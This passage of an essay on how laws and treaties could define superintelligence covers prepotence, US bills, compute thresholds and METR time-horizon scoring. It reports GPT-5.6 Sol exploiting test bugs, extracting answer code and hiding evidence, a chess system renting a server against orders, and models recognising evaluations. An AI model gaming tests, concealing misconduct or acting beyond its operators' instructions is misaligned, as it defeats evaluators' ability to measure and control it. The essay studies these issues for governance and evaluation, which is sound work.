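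One workable rule would treat agents as a single system when one operator can direct them towards a shared result, and would also rate each model by itself. The rule would cover the ten specialists and exclude strangers who only trade messages. It would miss agents that start cooperating without an operator's direction, so a drafter worried about that case should add a second condition based on how the agents behave.

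A definition that counts a group of agents as one system has to compare it with a group of human experts. If it compares the group with one expert at a time, a large enough collection of mediocre programs could qualify as superintelligent in any domain where having more agents helps.

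## Writing a legal definition: by ability or by power over the world

Suppose a company installs the same AI model twice. One copy answers questions on a single terminal and has no other connection to the world. The other has a network connection, a bank account and permission to start thousands more copies of itself. The two have the same intellectual ability, but the connected copy could do far more by itself. A law that defines superintelligence by ability would treat them alike, while one that defines it by power over the world might cover only the connected copy.

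Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, like most later ones, is based on ability. Some writers on AI risk think ability is the wrong criterion, and recent legal drafts tend to combine it with power over the world.

### Prepotence

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, the AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020) proposed a concept based on power. They call an AI system or technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat, currently the Earth, in a way that is at least as impactful as humanity and that humanity could not stop.

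- An AI system is any collection of one or more automated decision-making units. The units need not cooperate or come from the same developer.
- "At least as impactful as humanity" means that the effects would be at least as significant as everything people have done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- "Unstoppable to humanity" means that no group of people living at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if they all suddenly agreed to. Merely changing the form it takes doesn't count as stopping it.

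The condition about agreement makes the concept stricter than it first appears. If governments could shut a system down but fail to agree to do so until it has done enormous damage, the system is not prepotent. The broad meaning of "system" also avoids the problem of whether ten specialist agents and a router are one system or eleven, since any collection counts as a system.

A prepotent system is not harmful by definition. Critch and Krueger use a separate term, "misaligned prepotent AI", for systems whose deployment humanity could not survive. They expect most prepotent systems to be of this kind unless developers take great care, because people need particular air, temperatures and food, while machines already work under the ocean and on Mars.

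They had two reasons for not starting from superintelligence. First, a system could threaten human survival without most of the abilities Bostrom lists, such as general wisdom. Similarly, a virus can destroy a large animal just by getting past its immune system and copying itself. Second, Bostrom's arguments for expecting a superintelligence to be unstoppable seem to assume something like a rational agent pursuing goals, and they wanted a concept that also applied to systems that don't behave like one.

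Critch and Krueger suggest that any of three capabilities might make a system prepotent. One is outperforming the combined efforts of the world's top scientists and engineers at independent research. Another is copying itself and using up physical resources faster than civilisation can respond. The third is the social skill to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources. A legislator could restrict all three without defining superintelligence.

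Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI's impact depends on power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, rather than on intelligence. If they are right, a legislator worried about risk should look first at the access, money and authority that people give a system, since people can withhold any of these.

### Whether power can serve as a threshold

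The main objection to a power-based definition is that power depends on how and where someone deploys a system. A program that spreads across the internet might be unstoppable while most computers share a security flaw, and easy to stop once their owners fix it. Since prepotence is relative to the people living at the time and what they can do, the program would stop being prepotent even though its code was the same. Under such a definition, a developer could hardly know in advance whether building the program was legal.

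A system's power may also become evident too late for a regulator to act. Nobody can run a trial that gives a system the chance to take over the world, and a court order won't stop a system that has already proved unstoppable. If a technology becomes prepotent when it is already in use, Critch and Krueger count that moment as the deployment of prepotent AI. They also list a failure to recognise prepotence beforehand among the ways a catastrophe could begin. Allowing for late discovery makes sense in a study of risk, but a regulator needs a test that gives its result earlier.

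The definition depends on what would happen if a system were deployed, so an examiner can apply it to a system that is still in the laboratory. But the examiner would have to predict this from evidence of what the system can do, such as whether it can copy itself or break into other computers, and so would still be testing abilities.

A power-based law also has to address causation. Critch and Krueger ask whether a system that builds a second system has "brought about" what the second one does. They leave the question open, but a legislator has to settle it because the first system's developer would raise it in court.

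Definitions based on ability have the opposite weakness. An examiner can apply them before release, but a test score doesn't show whether a system is dangerous. The two approaches work better together. Legislators can decide which abilities matter by considering how much power over the world they would give a system, and then write those abilities into the law.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that exhibits, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", all of the following:

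1. It can operate autonomously and effectively for long periods "in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives".
2. It can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
3. It can potentially modify or enhance its own functions independently, in ways that could plausibly get round human control and pose unprecedented risks to humanity.

An open-ended environment is one whose possible situations and actions nobody has listed in advance, though S. 2938 does not define the phrase. Because of this condition, a system that can work only within fixed boundaries, however well it thinks, is not a superintelligence under the bill.

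The word "match" sets the bar at human level, so the bill uses "superintelligence" for what most researchers would call an AGI. The condition on self-modification is also easier to meet than it looks, because the words "potentially" and "could plausibly" mean that an examiner would not have to see the system escape anyone's control.

Each condition concerns what the AI "can enable a device or software" to do. This handles the system boundary sensibly, because an examiner would rate a model by what it achieves inside a harness. It also stops a developer from escaping the definition just by running a capable system in a closed setting.

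The bill deals with disobedience separately, in a list of seven "loss-of-control" scenarios. These include deviating from the operators' rules and operating beyond the scope they intended. The chess system that rented a server against the organiser's orders did both. But only the last scenario mentions harm. Read literally, the list also covers a chatbot that answers in English after its user has asked for French. Counting the incidents that fit the list would therefore reveal little about danger.

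S. 2938 would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy, which would advise Congress on preventing or managing superintelligence, with nationalisation as one option. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to take part or face a fine of at least $1 million a day. A mistake in the bill's definition of superintelligence would distort the advice to Congress, but no ban or penalty depends on that definition.

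### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A mistake would have more serious consequences under the Sanders-Casar bill, which would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying a superintelligence. Individuals could go to prison, and companies would face what *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary of the proposal, calls the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September, and their description of the definition changed between those dates. The later wording comes from Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

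| | 3 September | 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Level of ability | "Match or exceed" human performance | "Exceeds" human performance |
| Breadth | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | "Most domains" |
| Systems that someone could easily modify to qualify | Included | Not mentioned |
| Power | Able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government | Able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

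In both versions, a system qualifies if it meets either the ability test or the power test, whereas S. 2938 requires it to meet every condition. For example, a program that could only design a lethal microbe would fail the ability test but might meet the power test.

The earlier wording, "match or exceed", would ban AGI, which several companies openly aim to build, while the later "exceeds" would allow a system that only equals people. Dropping "undermining" also narrows the ban, since a persuasive propaganda program might undermine a government without overthrowing it. Neither version specifies which humans a system has to surpass. If the comparison is with a typical adult, a prosecutor could argue that some existing models already exceed human performance in most domains. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to give people fair notice of what it forbids, so the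 sponsors have a reason to specify the comparison group.

Other accounts describe the definition differently. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives the power test as the ability to "plan and execute" humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a definition made up of specific abilities, such as speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission and continuing to run when someone tries to shut the system down.

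Those abilities look much like the "superintelligence precursor characteristics" that the bill also bans. According to Roll Call, these include being able to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. Such characteristics are much easier to test for than the disempowerment of humanity, and a ban on them takes effect earlier. But the list can also cover systems nobody wants to ban, such as a poker program that deceives people by bluffing. It therefore needs its own thresholds. For instance, it could count deception only when a system deceives its operators about something that affects their control of it.

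Crowell & Moring report that the sponsors introduced the bill in both houses of Congress. It had not passed by early December 2026, and it will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January. Its prospects will be somewhat better in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But President Trump told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence", and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if all members vote.

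Some newer proposals focus on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. Crowell & Moring report that Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor of the Sanders-Casar bill, plans to propose prohibiting models capable of this until federal safeguards are in place. Evaluators can look for this ability without first agreeing on what superintelligence is.

### The draft treaty and the 2025 statement

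In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence. The introduction describes superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", but the treaty's own definition depends on whether an AI could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

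That definition describes the outcome the treaty is meant to prevent, but inspectors couldn't safely test for it, so Scher and colleagues don't use it to decide when development must stop. They want to halt progress before anyone builds even an AGI that could automate AI research, since such a system might lead to superintelligence within months or a few years. Inspectors would enforce restrictions on chips, training runs and research.

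The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement defines superintelligence purely by ability, as outperforming everyone at essentially every cognitive task. Scher and colleagues report that it calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do so safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. Control is only a condition for lifting the prohibition. If uncontrollability were part of the definition, a developer could avoid the prohibition by claiming that its system was controllable and therefore not a superintelligence, whereas under the statement it would first have to convince other scientists.

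### Executive Order 14434

The executive order of September 2026 gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that *15 U.S.C. § 9401* gives to artificial intelligence. The statute covers any machine-based system that can predict, recommend or decide things in ways that affect a real or virtual environment, in pursuit of "human-defined objectives". The definition makes none of these distinctions and sets no minimum level of ability or power, so an email filter would probably qualify.

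A developer might argue that this definition excludes a system that sets its own goals, because the system's objectives are not "human-defined". The argument is weak, since such a system can presumably also work towards goals that people give it, but dropping the phrase would be safer in any definition that has to cover such systems. S. 2938 uses nearly the same phrase in its definition of AI.

The order alters no statute and places no obligations on private parties, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had until about 28 November to send the President a proposed definition. He has to assess whether it should modify, expand upon or supersede the statutory definition of AI, and only Congress can enact the result. No proposal seems to have become public by early December, but he may have delivered one, since the order doesn't specify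 whether it will be published. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), Trump said after the midterm elections that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. He did not announce a new meaning for it.

Kratsios's choice could affect many existing laws. A legal analysis on Mondaq notes that contracts, grants, agency guidance and the law that set up the national AI initiative all rely on the current definition of AI. If a narrow definition of superintelligence replaced that one, they would apply only to systems that may not exist yet. If "Super Intelligence" keeps its present breadth, a later law that banned it without redefining the term would also ban email filters. Congress could avoid both results by keeping one term for AI in general and defining another for systems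 far beyond human ability.

### Three systems under seven definitions

Three hypothetical systems show where the texts differ. The first is a chess engine that beats every human player and does nothing else. The second is a sealed question-answerer that is strongly superhuman in every science but no better than an ordinary person outside science. It has no network connection and only prints answers for a few scientists. The third is a self-modifying agent that is about as able as a person at most tasks. It acts alone in open-ended environments for weeks and can rewrite its own code in ways that might evade its operators' control.

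| Text | Chess engine | Sealed question-answerer | Self-modifying agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepotence | No | Not while people can stop acting on its answers | Only if it spreads faster than people can respond |
| S. 2938 | No | No, unless it "can easily be modified" | Yes |
| Sanders-Casar, 3 September | No | Yes, if the sciences are a "broad range" | Yes |
| Sanders-Casar, 23 September | No | Only if the sciences make up "most domains" | Not by ability, and probably not by power |
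| Draft treaty | No | Only if it can get people to carry out its plan | Probably not |
| 2025 statement | No | No | No |
| Executive Order 14434 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

S. 2938 can cover an agent that is no cleverer than its operators while excluding a system that outperforms every living scientist but only answers questions. The bill may well be meant to work this way, since an agent that acts alone and changes itself is harder to control. If the question-answering system also became the world's best lawyer, negotiator and novelist, it would be a superintelligence under the 2025 statement and Bostrom's definition, but still not under S. 2938, as long as it only answered questions and nobody could easily turn it into an agent.

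A sealed system could still cause harm through the scientists who act on its answers, since they may not understand everything they are building. If the system had the goal of getting a particular machine built, it could describe the machine as something else. Even with no goals of its own, it could help a scientist with bad intentions. The Sanders-Casar list of precursors might cover such a system, because one that is superhuman in biology and chemistry could presumably help design weapons. The same list would cover the self-modifying agent, which the later version of the bill's main definition probably misses.

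The power tests are hard to apply to the self-modifying agent because its power depends on how many copies of it are running. One human-level agent probably could not overthrow a government, but a hundred thousand copies working day and night might. Whether the agent can make that many copies depends on how much computing power it can rent or steal, which an examiner would miss by considering only one copy on one computer.

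### "Can easily be modified to exhibit"

Without this phrase, a developer could avoid S. 2938 by leaving out one component and letting customers add it. The earlier Sanders-Casar summary also includes the phrase. But almost any capable model is a few steps away from something more dangerous, and neither text specifies how many steps count as easy.

Someone could turn the sealed question-answerer into an agent by connecting it to a network and writing a short program that asks it what to do next, carries out the answer and reports what happened. A competent programmer might do this in a day. It is less certain whether the agent would work well for weeks in an open-ended environment. The agent would also need to match people across most domains and be able to change its own functions. Because it is superhuman in computer science, it could probably design improvements to itself, but it would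 need access to its own files to install them. S. 2938 covers the question-answerer only if all of these changes together are easy.

The law also needs to specify who makes the changes. A developer who holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can retrain it, while a customer who only sends it questions can do much less. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can retrain the model. The wording doesn't require a human to make the changes, so read literally, it also covers a system that falls short of superintelligence but could easily modify itself to reach it.

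What counts as an easy modification also changes with time. A modification that takes a specialist team a year may take an afternoon once someone publishes a good harness. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles by changing only the harness. A model could therefore legally become a superintelligence because of software that other people wrote after its release. That may be right for safety, but it would be unfair to imprison the developer for it.

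A clearer clause would limit the effort allowed to modify a system. It might cover any system that ten skilled engineers with access to the weights could modify to meet the definition within 30 days, for less than $1 million, using tools available on the day of release. These numbers are arbitrary, but examiners could attempt the modification within such limits, and a developer would know what to test before release.

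### Training compute as a proxy

Ability and power are both hard to measure in advance, so drafters often add a proxy, a measurable quantity that tends to accompany them. The usual choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and inspectors can partly check it because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

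| Text | Operations in training | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, Monitored Threshold | More than 10^22 | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Draft treaty, Strict Threshold | More than 10^24 | Prohibited |
| S. 2938 | More than 10^26 | Developer has to join the testing program |

Scher and colleagues set their limits low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B. The treaty would prohibit new training runs of that size, though few people would call either model a superintelligence. Both models also fall far below the threshold in S. 2938.

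The treaty also forbids anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second, a small group with 16 chips could secretly train past the Monitored Threshold in about a week, but would need about two years to pass the Strict Threshold.

A compute threshold gets weaker as training methods improve, because developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations. Suppose a dangerous system needs C operations today, and the requirement halves every h months. After t months it needs

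C × 2^(−t/h),

which falls below a threshold T once

t > h × log₂(C/T).

If C is 8 × 10^26 and h is 12 months, the threshold in S. 2938 stops covering the system after three years. The Strict Threshold covers it for almost ten years, because its T is a hundred times lower. If h is 6 months, both periods halve. Nobody can say how long either threshold would cover the system, because the true value of C is unknown.

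Lowering the threshold as methods improve would help, but S. 2938 makes this slow. The Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it takes effect only if a joint resolution of Congress approving it becomes law. The treaty lets its members change the thresholds after it takes effect. It also restricts research into better training methods, which addresses the cause of the problem, but inspectors will find this research much harder to detect than a building full of chips.

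Training compute doesn't reflect improvements made after training. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness than in another, with the same training compute. A developer could also train ten specialist models with 5 × 10^25 operations each. Together they would use five times the S. 2938 threshold, but none would exceed it if each were counted separately. Conversely, a developer who used 10^27 operations to train a chess engine would have to join the testing program, even though the engine could only play chess.

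Even a good threshold can apply too late. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a generally favourable commentary, the bill misses the chance to require disclosure before training begins or before a company uses a system internally. The bill defines deployment as giving access to people outside the developer's custody, so a company could use a superintelligence internally without deploying it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began during a test, which suggests that a system can do damage before anyone releases it. A limit on training runs, such as the treaty's, applies before the system exists.

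## Testing a system that may break the rules of the test

A law with an ability threshold needs a test, and the examiner has to decide how to score results that a system got by breaking the test's rules. AI forecasters often cite a measure called the time horizon, which rates a system by how long the tasks it can do take people. In June 2026, the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was either about 11 hours or more than 270, depending only on how rule-breaking results were scored.

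### How to measure a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, defines the 50% time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system is expected to complete half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, but people often mistake it for how long a system can work alone. When AI agents complete a task, they usually do so several times faster than people.

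To find a task's length, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed, one in 2 hours and one in 8, the task's length is 4 hours. When METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

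The AI then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p(t) is the probability of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the system should succeed at 80% of 1-hour tasks, half of 4-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore only 1 hour. The curve also smooths over large differences between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

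The comparison group is much weaker than most definitions of superintelligence require. METR's professionals are skilled but new to each project, and most of the tasks come from three fields. A system could have a very long time horizon and still perform worse than the best specialist, or worse than any person at persuasion.

Long horizons are also poorly measured. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, only 31 took people 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of those. It now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

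The human times are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons and found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. If the human times were systematically off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 10-hour horizon could become 4.3 or 23 hours. The horizons' doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every variation, which makes the trend more reliable than any single value, but a statute would have to apply its threshold to a single value.

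Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A longer horizon is still good evidence of a more capable system, but a horizon ten times as long doesn't mean ten times the ability. This matters to anyone who wants to define "greatly exceeds" as a multiple of a human horizon.

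### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

For these tasks, METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol did both. It hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

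METR then calculated the horizon in three ways.

| What happens to a cheating attempt | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How much will the system get done within the rules, given how it behaves? |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How well does it do in the runs where it follows the rules? |
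| Counts as a success | Over 270 hours | Not given | What can it get the test to accept, by any route? |

METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, and most examiners would do the same. This suits a customer who would reject a program that passes its tests only because it contains stolen answers. But the score then depends on whether the model cheats as well as on its ability. If OpenAI trained the model to stop cheating, its horizon could rise even if it learned nothing new about software.

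Counting cheating as success suits a security analyst, who needs to know what the system can do when it ignores instructions. But the resulting number is hard to interpret as a time, because METR timed people solving the task as intended. Suppose that takes them 20 hours, while finding the answer file would take a skilled hacker 30 minutes. A system that finds the file gets credit for a 20-hour task after doing something much easier. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, but the score is no evidence that Sol could do seven weeks of work without cheating. It also doesn't show that Sol could break into other systems as easily, since their bugs would be different.

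Discarding the runs in which a system cheats can make it look more capable than it is. A system may cheat because it is stuck, in which case the discarded runs are mostly ones it would have failed. Discarding a run is reasonable when it fails for a reason unrelated to the task, such as a power cut, but cheating is rarely unrelated.

In a hypothetical test of 100 runs on long tasks, a system solves 20 honestly, fails 20 honestly and cheats successfully in the other 60. It scores 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 50% (20 out of 40) if the examiner discards the cheating runs. Its true score is what it would have achieved if someone had closed the loopholes beforehand. If the system cheats when it is stuck, it might have solved only 6 of those 60, for a true score of 26%. If it cheats because cheating is quicker, it might have solved 48 of them, for a true score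 of 68%. Discarding the cheating runs gives 50% in both cases, which is too high in the first and too low in the second.

In Sol's case, discarding the runs also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The long end of the curve depended on the few long tasks that remained, so the confidence interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

If reviewers caught every violation, Sol's horizon without the loopholes should lie between the first score and the third, apart from sampling error, because without them each cheating run would have either succeeded or failed. That range is so wide that a law with a threshold of 100 hours would cover Sol under one scoring rule and exempt it under the other two.

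METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on confidential information. An inspector enforcing a ban would need evidence that does not depend on the developer in these ways.

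### Longer tasks and messier ones

METR has since changed what it measures. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including competing to train a small language model quickly and rating conceptual arguments. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a wider set of results on models' ability to do AI research. Some of the new tasks are far longer than the old ones and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse where the work requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

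A similar gap appears in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of 4 to 8 hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 35% for launching them.

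Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that time horizons badly overstate what AI can do. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. Early in the year, METR's chart had put Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours. Naam blames automatic grading, which favours tasks with clear-cut answers.

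Naam is right that a horizon measured on METR's tasks doesn't transfer to a company's daily work, and METR warned against assuming that it does. But part of the gap comes from who does the tasks. An employee who knows the project can finish a task much faster than the outsiders METR timed, perhaps ten times as fast, so the same work counts as a shorter task inside the company. Naam accepts this but finds gaps of more than 30 times, which familiarity alone would not explain.

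These results matter for any claim that a system is ahead in virtually all domains. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

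### A test procedure that keeps the evidence

An evaluator can record enough for readers to apply whichever scoring rule suits their question. This takes four steps, each of which can fail in ways that leave evidence.

Before testing a system, the evaluator should tell it which tools, files and methods it may use. People who attempt the task for comparison should get the same rules. Someone also has to check that the task can be solved within them. The instructions are too vague if two reviewers read the same log and disagree about whether the system broke a rule. Another warning sign is a violation rate that changes sharply after a small rewording, as it did when Phan and colleagues replaced one sentence in a chess prompt. Users rarely list everything they forbid, so the test is worth running both with and without explicit prohibitions.

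During and after the runs, the evaluator has to record every departure from the rules. METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and then several people review them. To estimate how many violations this misses, an evaluator can plant known ones among the logs. In the example with 100 runs, suppose reviewers recorded 60 cheating runs but caught only 90% of the planted ones. The real number of cheating runs is then probably about 67, which means about 7 of the 20 successes counted as honest involved cheating. The score with cheating counted as failure falls from 20% to about 13%. Even this may be too high, because a system that hides evidence of its cheating could be harder to catch than a planted example. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, Sol did try to hide such evidence.

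The record of a test should separate what the system did wrong from what the evaluators did wrong. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in every uninterrupted run. But Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error had started the models further inside the network than AISI intended, though without login details. Neither model broke a rule by using that access. The results show what an intruder already inside the network could do, but not that the models could have got in from outside.

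The third step is to publish the score under all three rules, along with the number of tasks left after discarding runs. If the scores are close, the choice of rule hardly matters. If they fall on opposite sides of a legal threshold, the test has not shown whether the system meets the definition, and averaging the scores would not help. It is better to rerun the affected tasks with the loopholes closed, which shows directly what the system does without them. This can take several rounds, because a capable system may find another loophole.

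Finally, the evaluator should separately report how often the system broke the rules, grouping the results by task length and by whether the instructions stated the rule. A single average could hide that a system behaves well on easy tasks and cheats on most of the hard ones. The rate also depends on the harness and the prompt, so readers need to know both.

A low rate of violations in a test is reassuring only if the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. METR considered it a good sign that Sol's misconduct was fairly open, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it might worry more if a later model showed much less misconduct, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. The clearest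 sign that a reported rate is too low would be a kind of violation in ordinary use that never appeared in the test, so evaluators need access to the developer's incident records as well as the model.

### When a test has no room left at the top

Even a system that follows every rule can become too capable for a test to measure. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that a very good model and an extremely good one can both score 100%, so their scores don't show which is better. Researchers call such a test saturated.

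Epoch AI declared FrontierMath Tier 4, its set of very difficult mathematics problems, saturated in September 2026. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

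Astra's full marks on 43 problems are strong evidence that it can solve hard mathematical problems whose answers the examiners already know. They rule out any claim that current AI is poor at advanced mathematics. But Bostrom's definition requires a large lead over people in virtually all domains. The score does not show how far Astra outperforms mathematicians, because that would require them to attempt the same problems under the same limits. The test also did not cover law, persuasion or choosing which mathematical problems are worth solving.

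Models may soon solve harder tests too. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Once two models always succeed, an evaluator can still compare the resources they use. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, compared with $429 for its predecessor. This difference distinguishes the two models but doesn't show which harder tasks either could solve. AISI therefore describes its results as the models' minimum capabilities.

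Replacing a saturated test is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says many academics were shocked in 2024 that GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions, cost about $100,000. Measuring how long people take on long tasks could cost much more. At $100 an hour, five attempts at a 100-hour task would cost $50,000, and 50 such tasks would cost $2.5 million. If every attempt at a task fails, the evaluator still pays for them but gets no human completion time.

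Directly comparing a system with human experts is not feasible under the most demanding definitions. Genewein and colleagues' threshold involves tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. Even 10,000 people working 2,000 hours a year for ten years would spend 200 million hours on one problem, while METR stops trusting its measurements at 16 hours.

The examiners may also be less able than the system. This may not matter much in mathematics, because a person or a program can check a proof they could not have found. Epoch AI reports in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that the faster progress it detects is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy. AI may have improved less in other subjects, or its improvement there may be harder to measure.

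When examiners grade against their own answers, their mistakes limit the score a correct system can get. If the answer key is wrong on 5 of 100 questions, a system that answers every question correctly scores 95, while one that makes the same 5 mistakes as the examiners scores 100. Such errors are common even in careful work. Epoch's June 2026 correction of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of its problems.

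The difficulty is greater when there is no answer key. METR's staff rejected all the evaluations that AI models had designed. The staff could presumably recognise a useful evaluation, so their verdict is evidence about those models. A future system far better than the staff at this work might propose a test whose value they could not see, and they would give that test the same low mark as a useless one. They could instead run the test and see whether it finds faults that other methods later confirm, but that takes longer, and for a new research direction it could take years.

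High marks from a weaker examiner are no more reliable, because a system can earn them by being persuasive. It can argue convincingly for a wrong answer without opening a forbidden file or exploiting a bug, so the log shows no departures and the system gets full marks under all three scoring rules.

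## Safety analysis when the boundaries are fixed

Examiners who can't reliably mark a system's answers may still be able to limit what those answers can affect. Suppose the organiser of the chess tournament moves the AI system to a separate computer with no network connection and no access to the position file. The computer receives a position and returns a move. People in the hall can then know that a move can't overwrite the file, even if they don't understand the move.

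An analyst can examine a system with a fixed domain in five steps:

1. State the inputs, the outputs and the conditions of use.
2. List the hazards that can arise under those conditions.
3. Show that no output can have effects beyond the domain.
4. Test the system on inputs like the ones it will meet.
5. Watch for departures from the stated conditions once people are using it.

The chess computer's input is a legal position, and its output is one legal move. The conditions are one opponent, one clock and one unchanged version of the program. The hazards include losing on time and passing a coded message to an accomplice through the choice of moves.

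The organiser can limit the outputs by adding a small separate program that discards anything that isn't a legal move. No chess position has more than 218 legal moves, so a move carries less than 8 bits of information (log₂ 218 ≈ 7.8). A game of 40 moves can carry about 310 bits at most, roughly enough for a short sentence. People can read every line of this program, which they can't usefully do with a large model, so this part of the analysis doesn't depend on how clever the model is.

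### Operational design domains

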